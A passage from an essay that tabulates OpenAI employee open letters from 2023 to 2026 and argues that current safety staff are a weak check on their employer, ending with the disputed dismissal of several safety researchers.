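| Staff letter, November 2023 | 702 on the last leaked list, all named | Murati and other executives signed first |
| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | 4, all anonymous | The letter demanded concessions from them |
| Restructuring petition, April 2025 | None among the nine OpenAI names reported | They wanted the restructuring |
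| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Some of several hundred, the rest from Google | Altman had supported the same limits |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | 330 on the first day, some anonymous | OpenAI endorsed it |

Current employees signed in large numbers when OpenAI's leaders had signed or voiced similar views. Letters that put signatories in conflict with those leaders drew mostly former employees. Five letters are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in other ways. "Right to Warn" called for anonymous reporting, for example, and its organisers may have sought only a few signatures. But the pattern fits the worry that current safety staff are a weak check on their employer, even when many privately disagree with it.

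Gao is an exception, and so perhaps are Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. If they did share information with outsiders, as the company alleged, they put outside scrutiny of OpenAI ahead of its confidentiality rules, which is close to what "Right to Warn" argued employees should be free to do. But the facts are in dispute, so the case is better evidence of what OpenAI would not tolerate than of the researchers' loyalties.
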